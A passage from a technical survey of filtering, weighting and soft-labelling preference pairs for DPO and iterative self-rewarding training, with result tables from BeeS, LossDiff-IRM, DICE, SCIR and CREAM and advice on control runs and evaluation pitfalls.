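| Target margin | Size of the first push, $p^* - 0.5$ | Final rate, $p^*(1-p^*)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.007 |

Pairs with large true margins converge fastest at the start of training and slowest at the end. The fast start fits Deng and colleagues' observation that the training loss drops quickly on large-margin pairs. Fast convergence does not make a pair valuable, though. A tied pair has the fastest final rate, but it starts at its target, so the model learns nothing from it.

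Most datasets give each pair only one label. Training then pushes the policy in an arbitrary direction on a tied pair, as strongly as if the preference were clear, and the margin of a clear pair has no finite target. All pairs also share the policy's parameters, so training on one changes the margins of others. The one-pair calculation leaves out this effect, which influence functions are meant to measure.

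### How many pairs to keep

Qi and colleagues varied the number of pairs they selected from SHP, always taking those with the smallest margins first. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

| Share kept | Pairs | Total | Harder chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19,000 | 62.83 | 58.67 |
| 10% | 39,000 | 70.56 | 63.42 |
| 15% | 58,000 | 71.06 | 64.51 |
| 20% | 77,000 | 70.81 | 63.72 |
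| 30% | 116,000 | 69.78 | 62.04 |
| 50% | 193,000 | 69.92 | 61.78 |
| 100% | 385,000 | 70.08 | 60.39 |

The recommended share to keep is the 10–15% of pairs with the lowest margins, but from 10% upwards the totals differ by only 1.3 points. At 5%, the total drops by almost 8 points. This may be because the pairs with the very lowest margins contain many reversed labels, which the next 5% partly offset. A shortage of data seems an unlikely cause, because on Skywork fewer than 8,000 pairs gave 75.88%. Training on the second 5% alone would test the reversed-label explanation. If it did better than the first 5%, the filter would need a lower limit on the margin as well as an upper one.

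Deng and colleagues varied the size of the BeeS subset for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Llama-UltraFeedback and reduced $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01. Training on about 3,000 pairs then matched training on the full dataset of nearly 60,000. The lower $\beta$ matters because a pair's gradient weight is $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the unscaled implicit margin. At $\Delta = 50$, the weight is 0.007 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.38 with $\beta = 0.01$. A pair therefore continues to affect the policy long after its weight would have become negligible at the higher $\beta$, so fewer pairs can change the policy by the same amount.

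A small $\beta$ makes training less stable. In Deng and colleagues' overtrained runs with $\beta = 0.01$, which produced some garbled text, AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates fell by more than ten points. The best subset size at one $\beta$ may not suit another, so subset size and $\beta$ need to be tuned together.

LossDiff-IRM does best with a much larger share of the data than BeeS. When the researchers removed 0, 10, 20 or 30% from each end of both rankings, performance roughly rose and then fell as more was removed, and their chosen settings keep 52–64% of the data. BeeS selects pairs from the top of a ranking and can stop early, while LossDiff-IRM removes the extremes. The one limit Deng and colleagues set on the size of a BeeS subset is that it should exclude pairs with negative margins.

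A rough calculation shows how the number of pairs trades off against label noise. If a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the useful signal in each label is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, while the random variation stays about the same. When each label carries little information, $n$ noisy labels therefore provide about as much information as $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean ones. The next table applies this to the invented dataset from earlier, which has 64,000 pairs and two independent signals.

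| Pairs used | Number | Share wrong | Equivalent clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64,000 | 25% | 16,000 |
| At least one signal agrees with the label | 52,000 | 13.5% | 27,800 |
| The first signal agrees | 40,000 | 10% | 25,600 |
| Both signals agree | 28,000 | 3.6% | 24,100 |

Every filter beats the full dataset here, and the most lenient one does best. A stricter filter is better when the number of training pairs is fixed in advance. With 6,000 pairs, those that both signals approve are equivalent to about 5,200 clean labels, while random pairs are equivalent to 1,500.

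By this measure, 6,000 good pairs should never beat all 64,000. When a small subset does beat the full dataset, cleaner labels alone probably do not explain it. Two likely reasons are overtraining on the larger dataset, as the TL;DR results suggested, and systematic label errors, which more pairs do not average out.

### Weighting pairs and adjusting their targets

A filter gives every pair a weight of 0 or 1, so it discards a pair just below the cut-off. Intermediate weights keep some of that pair's information. In the same example, the best weights are proportional to $1-2\varepsilon$, which gives 0.93 for pairs that both signals support and 0.5 for pairs on which they disagree. With these weights, the 52,000 pairs are equivalent to 30,100 clean labels, compared with 27,800 under the lenient filter. The gain is only 8%, and it depends on knowing the error rates reasonably well.

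In DPO, a weight $w_i$ multiplies the loss of pair $i$. It changes how hard the pair pushes the policy but not where the push ends. With a single label and no opposing evidence, even a lightly weighted pair keeps widening its margin for as long as training continues. A target margin $\gamma_i$ offers more control:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \sigma(m_i - \gamma_i).$$

The gradient weight is now $\sigma(\gamma_i - m_i)$. At $m_i = 0$, it is 0.88 for a target of 2 and 0.12 for a target of −2, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. The target can be high for pairs with a clear preference and low or negative for doubtful ones. Zhang and colleagues' loss for several aspects of quality works this way, with the sum of the other aspects' margins as the target. The word "target" is slightly misleading because the loss still pushes the margin up after it passes the target, only more weakly.

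Soft labels do create a stopping point. If the combined signals give the label a calibrated probability $P_i$ of being right, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -P_i \log \sigma(m_i) - (1-P_i)\log \sigma(-m_i).$$

The margin of a single pair now settles at $\log(P_i/(1-P_i))$, which is 1.9 for a probability of 0.87 and zero for a probability of 0.5. Training therefore keeps the margin of a suspected tie near zero instead of pushing it in an arbitrary direction, and if a label is probably wrong, it gently pushes the margin the other way. This use of the scores requires real probabilities. The clipped projection in BeeS is unsuitable because it would treat the label of a pair with a margin of zero as almost certainly reversed.

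Weighting pairs gradually by margin still requires deciding whether to give more weight to confident pairs, which have large margins, or difficult ones, which have small margins. A wrong choice does less harm with gradual weights than with a cut-off that discards nine-tenths of the data.

Deng and colleagues compared BeeS with three changes to the DPO loss: SimPO, $\beta$-DPO, which varies $\beta$ during training, and $\alpha$-DPO, which uses an adaptive reward margin. These three mainly raised the length-controlled win rate, by less than BeeS did, and BeeS also raised the raw win rate. They did not test loss weights or targets built from the same external and implicit margins, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether discarding pairs uses those signals better than changing the loss. Selecting pairs can also help with losses other than DPO. When Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B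 with IPO, KTO and SLiC, 6,000 pairs chosen by BeeS gave better results than the full dataset each time, by more than 12 points with IPO.

The choice between filtering pairs and using weights or soft labels may depend on compute. All three need the same scores, but weights and soft labels still require training on nearly every pair, whereas a filter that keeps a tenth of the pairs cuts the compute for each later training run by about nine-tenths.

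## Filtering pairs that the model generates during training

As a policy trains on a fixed dataset, the responses in the dataset become less relevant to it. In one experiment, a second extra round of DPO on the same UltraFeedback pairs cut a 7B model's length-controlled win rate from 13.40% to 4.96%, though a Llama-3-8B model improved slightly. Iterative DPO keeps the data relevant by building new pairs from the current policy's responses in every round.

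### One round of iterative DPO

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score every response with a reward model.
3. For each prompt, label the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
4. Compute the pair's margins under the available signals, combine them and keep the pairs that qualify.
5. Train the policy on those pairs with DPO, then start again with the new policy.

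Standard iterative DPO skips step 4. Deng and colleagues added it, using 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts per round and five responses to each prompt. On four A100 GPUs, generating the 100,000 responses took about 1.5 hours and scoring them took about two hours. At the training speed they report, DPO would take about three hours on all 20,000 pairs and about 45 minutes on the 5,000 they kept. If computing the implicit margins takes about half an hour, filtering removes three-quarters of the pairs but reduces the round's total time by only about a quarter.

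If the filter also uses the external model that labels the pairs, only the implicit margin can show that a label is reversed.

### Errors in best-and-worst pairs

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response is then likely to be better than average and overrated, and the lowest-scoring one worse than average and underrated. The table gives the average gap between the two responses in a pair.

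| Pair | Gap in score | Gap in true quality | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 1.6 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Best and worst of 5 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 8% |
| Best and worst of 200 | 7.8 | 3.9 | under 0.1% |

Half of each gap is error. Picking the extremes still makes the labels more reliable, because the true gap grows too.

That benefit shrinks when the answers to a prompt differ little in quality. If the standard deviation of true quality is 0.3 instead of 1, the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers still differ by 2.4 in score, but only by 0.2 in true quality, and 31% of the labels are reversed. The problem barely shows in the reward model's own margin, but a second model with different errors would give these pairs an average margin of only 0.2.

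This fits Deng and colleagues' plot, in which many such pairs were ambiguous according to a second reward model. They conclude that much of the generated data is redundant or even harmful, and link the ambiguous pairs to poor prompts. But the plot cannot show how many labels are wrong. In the first example, a second model as accurate as the first would reverse 19% of the best-and-worst pairs from five responses, although only 8% are mislabelled.

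### Three rounds with BeeS

Deng and colleagues ran three rounds with all 20,000 pairs and three with the 5,000 that BeeS ranked highest. The table gives length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent, and the average length of the answers. (The paper's introduction swaps the labels of the two final win rates for the Instruct model.)

| Model and round | All pairs: LC / raw | Length | BeeS: LC / raw | Length |
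|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Base, 1 | 17.64 / 13.36 | 1,496 | 16.35 / 13.09 | 1,624 |
| Llama-3-8B Base, 2 | 23.06 / 22.45 | 1,897 | 23.79 / 24.17 | 1,901 |
| Llama-3-8B Base, 3 | 29.03 / 30.86 | 2,736 | 32.31 / 33.91 | 2,565 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1 | 40.51 / 43.90 | 2,173 | 42.20 / 45.74 | 2,091 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 2 | 42.51 / 49.23 | 2,366 | 46.40 / 50.60 | 2,316 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 3 | 44.51 / 53.12 | 2,860 | 48.49 / 54.99 | 2,774 |

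By the third round, the filter was ahead by 3 to 4 points on the length-controlled score and 2 to 3 points on the raw score, with a standard error of roughly 2.4 points on each gap. It did slightly worse on the Base model in the first round, but the difference was well within sampling error. It may also be that a model with no earlier preference training has more to gain at first from extra pairs, even noisy ones.

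The filter did little to stop answers getting longer. Between the first and third rounds, the Instruct model's answers grew by about a third with or without it. The Base model's grew by 58% with the filter and 83% without it. Neither margin included a correction for length.

The experiment did not include a run on 5,000 random pairs per round, so part of the gain may come from training on fewer pairs, as it did on TL;DR.

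*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes a random baseline, though for a different kind of selection. Its active selection method picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain, then the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margin, and then has a judge label them. For models of up to 7B, this gave no consistent gain in win rate over random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with Beaver-7B, a safety reward model, as the judge, random selection lowered average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across runs, while active selection left it unchanged.

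That method chooses pairs before they have labels, so it cannot reject a label that looks wrong. The result therefore doesn't contradict BeeS, but it shows that using pairs from the current policy can make random selection a strong baseline.

### Which response to reject

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that sampling more responses per prompt often does not help, though it should if the errors behave as the calculation above assumes. They increased the number of responses from 5 to 200 and trained Llama and Mistral models on the best and worst of each set. As the number grew, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got steadily worse, Llama-3-8B fluctuated, and the Mistral models eventually declined.

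To find out why, they marked seven points in each prompt's reward distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean $\mu$, and the points one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ above and below the mean. For each of four models, they trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. The policies performed best when the chosen response was at the maximum or $\mu + 2\sigma$ and the rejected response was at $\mu - 2\sigma$. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu - 2\sigma$ gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best response with the worst. Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu + \sigma$ gave only 34.63%.

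Three points is little more than one standard error, and the best of 21 results tends to be an overestimate. The similar pattern across models is stronger evidence.

Random scoring errors affect both ends of the range equally, so they alone would not explain why the highest-scoring response is a good choice but the lowest-scoring one is a poor choice. The lowest-scoring of 200 responses may instead be broken or off-topic, so the policy learns little from telling it apart from a good answer. The training loss supports this explanation, since it fell furthest on best-and-worst pairs even though other pairs produced better policies. Xiao and colleagues regard this as a sign of overfitting.

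Their practical recipe chooses the best of all the sampled responses and rejects the worst of five picked at random. More sampling then improves the chosen response without making the rejected one more extreme, and performance rose with the number of samples, up to a point. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but in a normal distribution it averages only $\mu - 1.16\sigma$, and averaging $\mu - 2\sigma$ would take the worst of nearly 30. The rejected response's exact position may therefore matter less than keeping it out of the far tail.

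### A policy that labels its own data

Some methods do without an external reward model and let the policy score its own responses, so its scoring errors become training labels. If the sign of the implicit margin $m$ decides which response is chosen, DPO pushes $m$ further from zero, with weight $\sigma(-|m|)$. Training on that pair therefore cannot correct a wrong sign, which can only change through training on other pairs that update the same parameters.

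The simplest case uses the log-probability of a response as its reward and the current policy $\pi_t$ as the reference. Putting both into the exact solution from the derivation of DPO gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. If a policy starts by giving three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first answer's probability rises to 66% after one round, 87% after two and 98% after three, whether or not that answer is correct.

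Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for this kind of reward in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They count a round as a failure if the policy gives its own most likely response a probability of one half or less. A single round can fail if the starting policy spreads its probability thinly over many responses, but the influence of that weak start fades exponentially over further rounds. The theorems therefore concern how strongly the policy favours one response, not whether people like its answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) lists several studies in which a policy drifted towards its own most likely answer, and advises checking gains from such rewards on more than one model.

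The implicit reward behaves differently because it measures change from a reference model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use it in a method called DICE. They start from a policy that has already had DPO on UltraFeedback, sample 16 responses per prompt and pair the best with the worst by implicit reward. The reward compares the latest policy with the one before it. If training fitted those rewards exactly, the result would be

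$$\pi_t \propto \pi_{t-1} \cdot \frac{\pi_{t-1}}{\pi_{t-2}}.$$

Each round would repeat the previous round's change in log-probabilities, so the loop would extend whatever the model had learned from the original preference data, including the data's biases.

Length was the clearest example. In the first round, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. DICE subtracts a penalty $\alpha|y|$ from each reward, where $|y|$ is the length in characters, and picks $\alpha$ to bring the average difference close to zero. Without mixing in any original data, one round on a 7B model called Zephyr gave these results:

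| Length penalty | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.32 | 15.37 | 2,570 |
| Balanced ($\alpha = 0.023$) | 18.88 | 19.31 | 2,109 |
| Twice as strong | 14.40 | 9.08 | 876 |

The full method also replays pairs from UltraFeedback, and an equal mix of replayed and generated pairs worked best on Zephyr. Over two rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 12.69% to 20.71% on Zephyr and from 18.20% to 27.55% on Llama-3-8B. Performance stopped improving after three rounds.

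The implicit reward also ranked the policy's own responses fairly well. On 500 pairs, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 preferences. Its lead over the second reward model is about one and a half standard errors.

### Agreement between two internal signals

Prompting a policy to judge answers provides a second internal signal. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that a Mistral-7B model's prompted judgments and implicit rewards disagreed on about half of its pairs in all three rounds, which is the rate expected by chance. The prompted judge was right on only about 50% of RewardBench pairs, so requiring its agreement would initially have discarded pairs almost at random.

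Their method, SCIR, therefore trains the two signals to agree and also filters out pairs on which they disagree. At each training step, both signals judge an unlabelled pair of randomly chosen responses. If at least one signal is confident, one part of the loss reduces the difference between their probabilities. DPO uses the pair only if the signals agree. The table shows Mistral-7B's results before and after three rounds of 4,000 prompts.

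| Source of labels | LC win rate at start | After three rounds | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 10.65 | 10.74 | 1,192 |
| Implicit reward | 10.66 | 14.15 | 1,390 |
| Skywork reward model | 10.18 | 15.91 | 1,291 |
| SCIR | 10.81 | 24.92 | 1,941 |

SCIR's 9-point lead over the external model is much larger than sampling error, but it cannot all be credited to the agreement filter, because SCIR also averages four judge prompts, corrects for length and updates its labels during training. In tests that repeated only the last round, removing the consistency loss lowered the result to 22.69%, and removing the agreement-based selection together with its continually updated labels lowered it to 22.43%, but each drop is only about one standard error.

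Training two signals to agree could teach them the same mistakes, which would make their agreement useless as a check. Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence against this. With the Instruct version of Mistral, the verdicts on which the two signals agreed became more accurate on RewardBench from round to round under SCIR, but less accurate under ordinary self-rewarding training.

### Agreement between successive models

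*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares how the current policy and its predecessor rank five responses to each prompt. Both rank the responses by implicit reward, measured against the initial model. Kendall's $\tau$ measures the correlation between the two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, and the consistency rate $C$ is the average of $(\tau+1)/2$ over all prompts. The best and worst responses form a pair, and training uses the soft-label loss from the previous section, with $C$ as the probability that the label is right.

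CREAM is meant to learn less from pairs on which the models disagree, but it uses one value of $C$ for the whole dataset. It therefore softens every label equally, and it removes no pairs.

Plain self-rewarding can be unstable, as measured by the consistency rate $C$. For Llama-3, the first comparison between a self-rewarded model and its predecessor gave $C = 0.39$, below the 0.5 expected from unrelated rankings. CREAM raised it to 0.73. At that rate, the margin of a pair trained in isolation would settle at about 1.0, whereas at 0.39 the same loss would favour the reversed label.

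The next table shows average accuracy on five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks after each of two rounds. Before the first round, Llama-3 scored 80.24% and Llama-2 scored 49.35%.

| Labels | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, hard labels | 80.99, then 80.71 | 48.00, then 40.08 |
| Implicit reward, softened by a hand-tuned constant | 80.89, then 81.29 | 48.22, then 49.95 |
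| CREAM | 81.72, then 83.37 | 48.83, then 50.51 |
| External reward model with benchmark answers | 83.09, then 82.12 | 58.86, then 59.35 |

CREAM and the hand-tuned constant both prevented Llama-2's collapse, but neither raised the model much above its starting point. External labels added 10 points. Softening the labels limits the damage from wrong ones but doesn't add information about which answers are right.

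High consistency between rounds is also weak evidence of accuracy, since each model is an update of the last. For Llama-3, CREAM's consistency rate rose to 0.92 at the next comparison, but a policy with a stable bias would score just as high. When Wang and colleagues used the external reward model instead of the previous model in the first round's consistency check, Llama-2's average rose from 48.8% to 50.2%, while Llama-3's hardly changed. This suggests that an external signal is most useful when the policy judges its own responses inaccurately.

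### When to recompute implicit scores

Each round produces new responses, so it requires at least one scoring pass. Whether the scoring model also needs an update depends on its role.

BeeS trains its small implicit scorer once, before the first round, and uses it in every round. Across rounds, the filter's length-controlled lead went from −1.3 to 0.7 to 3.3 points on the Base model and from 1.7 to 3.9 to 4.0 on the Instruct model, so the scorer showed no obvious sign of becoming outdated. A longer run could still lead the policy to produce kinds of answer the scorer has never seen. Relabelling a few dozen recent pairs by hand each round would help detect this.

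A policy that scores its own data has to use its latest version. Once a new round makes that version the reference as well, every implicit reward margin is zero, so DICE scores the data against the previous reference before training begins.

Less evidence supports rescoring pairs within a round. SCIR rescores at every step, but its results dropped only slightly without the changing selection. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) chooses the pair with the largest product of $\sigma(-m)$ and the external margin, which favours pairs with clear differences that the policy has not yet learned. Choosing the pairs once and training on them for several epochs gave comparable or better results than rescoring and was much more stable, so the method does this by default.

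Noisy labels are another reason for caution about frequent updates. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), ordinary iterative DPO on HH improved from 58.2% to 63.9% with clean labels, but its reward margins oscillated strongly at 30% label noise. The margins kept growing when the reference was a merge of several earlier models. A sensible default is therefore to score pairs once per round and keep the selection fixed until the round ends. This also allows a comparison of the round with and without the filter on the same generated responses.

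## Testing a filter and recognising its failures

Besides changing the overall quality of the labels, filtering makes the dataset smaller, reduces the number of training steps, and may change the mix of prompts. If a model trained on the filtered subset outperforms one trained on the full dataset, that result alone doesn't show which of these differences mattered, so a test needs control runs with the same starting model, learning rate and $\beta$.

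### Control runs, in order

The first control is a random subset of the same size as the filtered set. Training on it takes no more compute than the filtered run, and if the filter cannot beat it, the other tests are unnecessary. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* reports this comparison for the LossDiff-IRM filter on UltraFeedback. After training on a random 64% of the pairs, Llama-3.1-8B won 74.83% of comparisons with its starting model. It won 83.97% after training on the 64% that the filter selected, and 77.61% after training on the full dataset. Reducing the dataset at random therefore lowered the win rate by about three points, while using the filter to choose the same number of pairs raised it by about nine points over the random subset.

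The second control is a model trained on the full dataset for the same number of steps as the model trained on the filtered subset. Deng and colleagues train on every dataset for two epochs in batches of 32, which is about 3,800 steps for all of UltraFeedback and 375 for a 6,000-pair subset. A run matched to that subset draws 12,000 different pairs from the full dataset and trains on each once. Its learning-rate schedule has to finish within the 375 steps, because a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run has not been trained at the low learning rates that come at the end.

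One experiment in the first version of their paper varied the length of training. With $\beta = 0.01$ on Llama-UltraFeedback, training on the full dataset gave a length-controlled win rate of 38.65% with two epochs and 40.30% with one. Training on the pairs chosen by the product rule gave 43.66% with two epochs and 45.17% with one. The filter led by about five points, or two standard errors, in both cases. But if the subset held a tenth of the pairs, as in their other runs, even one epoch on the full dataset took five times as many steps as two epochs on the subset, so overtraining could still explain part of the lead.

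The third control is to train on pairs chosen by each signal alone, at the same retention rate as the combination. Most of the single-signal runs for LossDiff-IRM kept 80% of the pairs while the combination kept 64%, so comparing them mixes the effect of the second signal with that of stricter filtering. In one comparison that used equal numbers of pairs, for Qwen3-8B trained with SLiC, the combination beat LossDiff alone by 2.0 points on UltraFeedback prompts and 2.3 on AlpacaEval. Each gain was about one standard error, so the second signal's contribution is less certain than the unmatched comparisons suggest.

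### Training on the dropped pairs

The fourth control trains a policy only on the pairs the filter dropped. If they work as well as the kept pairs, the filter has not found a useful difference. The table gives the LossDiff-IRM results with DPO as length-controlled win rates, where 50% means no change from the starting model. The unfiltered sample is the validation set, which the researchers split off so that its GPT-4 score margins resembled those of the whole dataset.

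| Training pairs | Number | Llama-3.1-8B: UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1-8B: AlpacaEval | Qwen3-8B: UltraFeedback | Qwen3-8B: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | about 31,300 | 83.97 | 87.08 | 67.32 | 71.52 |
| All | 48,908 | 77.61 | 78.41 | 61.41 | 63.85 |
| Unfiltered sample | 12,227 | 72.77 | 73.26 | 61.73 | 67.81 |
| Dropped | about 17,600 | 64.25 | 61.15 | 54.82 | 58.33 |

The dropped set's poor result is not explained by its being smaller than the full dataset, because the unfiltered sample is even smaller and did better in every column. On UltraFeedback prompts, it beat the dropped pairs by 8.5 points for Llama and 6.9 for Qwen, more than three standard errors in both cases.

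The researchers also ran the comparison with SLiC and on Vicuna-Bench. Training on the selected pairs gave the best result in all 12 combinations of model, training method and benchmark, and training on the dropped pairs gave the worst in 11.

The dropped pairs, though less useful than the others, still improved both models in the table. If most of their labels were reversed, training on them should have made the models worse, as Deng and colleagues found with the pairs that had the most negative implicit margins. LossDiff-IRM discards both ends of each ranking, so its dropped set includes pairs with very low and very high scores. Training on each end separately would show whether both should be dropped.

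### Noise in the validation labels

The researchers tested how well LossDiff-IRM tolerates errors in its validation labels by randomly reversing between 10% and 40% of them, rerunning the selection and training new policies.

| Validation labels reversed | Llama-3.1-8B: UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1-8B: AlpacaEval | Qwen3-8B: UltraFeedback | Qwen3-8B: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.97 | 87.08 | 67.32 | 71.52 |
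| 10% | 83.79 | 85.99 | 63.78 | 68.75 |
| 20% | 80.76 | 81.30 | 66.70 | 69.57 |
| 30% | 80.71 | 82.03 | 65.98 | 69.16 |
| 40% | 79.02 | 80.37 | 63.90 | 68.35 |
| No filter, all pairs | 77.61 | 78.41 | 61.41 | 63.85 |

Performance fell as the noise increased, but the filter stayed ahead of full-data training in every row. The researchers attribute this to its tendency to select middling pairs, which they consider less sensitive to validation noise. A simpler reason may be that random reversals shrink the average validation gradient without changing its direction. At 40% noise, a fifth of the signal remains, and more than 12,000 pairs may be enough to recover it. Systematic errors, such as a bias towards longer answers, would change the direction, but this experiment did not include them.

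Qwen scored 2.9 points higher on UltraFeedback prompts at 20% noise than at 10%. More noise should not help, so the difference gives a rough idea of how much a single run can vary by chance.

Reversing 50% of the validation set's labels would be a useful extra test. The labels would then contain no information about preferences, so any remaining gain would have to come from something else, such as the implicit margin or the removal of unusual pairs.

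### Cleaner labels or a better win rate

A filter can raise the win rate without removing more wrong labels than right ones. It may shorten training, remove poor prompts or favour a style that the judge likes. It may also favour pairs whose chosen responses are better. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that if a dataset contains no high-reward responses, DPO has no explicit gradient signal to make such responses more likely. A pair with rewards of 20 and 0 has the same margin as a pair with rewards of 2 and −18, but only the first includes a response worth imitating. Comparing the average reward of the chosen responses before and after filtering helps to show whether the filter favours pairs with higher-reward chosen responses.

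The reverse can also happen, since a modest fall in label errors may leave the win rate unchanged. Label quality therefore needs its own measurement, and the most direct one is to read the pairs:

1. Draw 200 kept and 200 dropped pairs at random and mix them together.
2. Hide the labels and the filter's decisions, and shuffle the order of the two responses.
3. For each pair, record which response is better, or mark it as a tie or a broken prompt.
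4. Reveal the labels and compare the error rates of the two groups, leaving out the ties.

Suppose 10% of the kept labels and 25% of the dropped labels are wrong. With 200 pairs in each group, a reader who makes no mistakes would find a gap of about 15 points between the two error rates, with a standard error of 3.7 points. With 50 pairs in each group, the standard error would be 7.5 points, which leaves the result in doubt. The reader's mistakes shrink the gap. A reader who is wrong on 15% of pairs would disagree with 22% of the kept labels and 32.5% of the dropped ones, a gap of 10.5 points.

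Planting errors in the dataset takes less work but can mislead. A typical test reverses 5% of the labels at random and counts how many of those pairs the filter drops. Reversing a label changes the external margin from $m$ to $-m$, so a filter with threshold $\tau$ keeps a planted error exactly when the original margin was below $-\tau$. The result therefore depends only on how often the signal strongly agrees or strongly disagrees with the original labels. If the labels and the reward model both favour long answers, the filter will catch most planted errors but miss the errors that were already there. Checking pairs by hand can reveal this problem if the reader does not share the bias.

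### A judge with the same biases

If the judge and the reward model favour the same style, a filter can raise the win rate simply by selecting for that style. This could have happened in the published experiments. In Deng and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs, a GPT-4 model scored the original responses, wrote the AlpacaEval 2.0 reference answers and judged the results. In the LossDiff-IRM runs, Qwen3-32B judged the 8B models, one of which was Qwen3-8B. The researchers had every comparison judged in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels out a preference for the first answer but not for a particular style.

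When this failure occurs, the gain disappears if a judge from another company or human readers evaluate the outputs, or if the tests have checkable answers. Djuhera and colleagues used tests with checkable answers for mathematics and code.

The wording of the judge's prompt can also hide a decline in quality. Deng and colleagues' prompt for TL;DR describes a good summary as precise and concise but does not explicitly mention factual errors. With their HH prompt, the judge gives a single verdict on helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. A filter that made replies more helpful but less safe might show no change in the win rate, whereas separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness would reveal the trade-off.

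### Longer answers

Recording the average answer length next to every win rate makes it easy to see when answers are getting longer. Deng and colleagues did this for Mistral-7B-Instruct in the first version of their paper. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates in per cent and lengths in units the paper doesn't state.

| Training pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
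|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.11 | 14.72 | 1,676 |
| All | 18.00 | 18.77 | 4,189 |
| Random 6,000 | 19.42 | 16.64 | 1,621 |
| Low-Gap 6,000 | 13.31 | 14.35 | 2,525 |
| Sum of margins, 6,000 | 23.67 | 18.21 | 1,527 |
| Product rule, 6,000 | 26.04 | 20.53 | 1,568 |

The policy trained on the full dataset wrote answers more than twice as long as those of the policy trained on filtered pairs. Training on a random subset kept answers just as short, so the smaller amount of training, rather than the filter, probably prevented most of the growth in length. The product rule's contribution is its lead over the random subset, 6.6 points length-controlled and 3.9 raw, at almost the same length.

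Training set size does not fully explain the longer answers, because answers also grew after training on the 6,000 Low-Gap pairs. Deng and colleagues found that both this policy and the one trained on the full data had learned to fill their answers with hyperlinks, apparently because links make answers seem more credible. They consider the links unreliable because the model cannot check them. Reading a few dozen answers can reveal this habit, which average length does not show.

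Limiting answer length during evaluation can hide how much longer a policy's answers have become. The LossDiff-IRM evaluation stopped every answer at 512 tokens, so if a policy had learned to write 1,000-token answers, the only sign would be truncated endings.

### Lost topics

Applying one margin cut-off to a whole dataset can remove nearly all the pairs from some categories, because the typical margin varies with the task. Suppose code makes up 6,000 of 60,000 pairs, and a filter keeps 10% of the dataset but only 2% of the code pairs. The filtered subset then contains 120 code pairs out of 6,000, so code's share falls from 10% to 2%. The policy could get worse at programming while its score on a general chat benchmark improves.

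A table of retention rates by topic, language, prompt length and source shows which categories the filter removes most. In Djuhera and colleagues' data, their reward model contradicted the labels of a noticeable share of pairs in most task categories, so some loss in every category is normal. A category that loses far more than the rest should be checked by hand, because the cause could be bad labels, unfamiliar material or, as with minority preferences, an unusual but accurate view. Choosing the top pairs within each category keeps the original mix but lets in weaker pairs from noisy categories.

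Benchmark scores also need to be broken down by category, because a total score can hide a loss in one category, as it partly did for Qi and colleagues' reward models.

### Transfer to another model

A subset that helps one model may not help another. When Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Low-Gap selection scored about 3 to 5 length-controlled points higher than random selection, but on Mistral it scored 6 points lower. The Mistral run also used a different dataset, so the model may not be the only cause.

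LossDiff-IRM's selections overlap less across model families, but this does not prove that each model needs its own subset, because two different subsets can be equally good. A direct test would be to train each model on its own subset, on the other model's subset and on a random one. If a model does clearly better when trained on its own subset, the selection has to be repeated for every new model, which takes more compute.

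BeeS seems to transfer better, since its Llama-based scorers also chose useful pairs for Mistral and Qwen-2.5-7B. The Mistral result shows only that the scoring method transfers, because the pairs came from Mistral's own responses. One model's responses may not suit other models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained about eight points more from the dataset built on its own responses than from the original UltraFeedback, but switching datasets helped the Base model much less.

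### Broken output at a small beta

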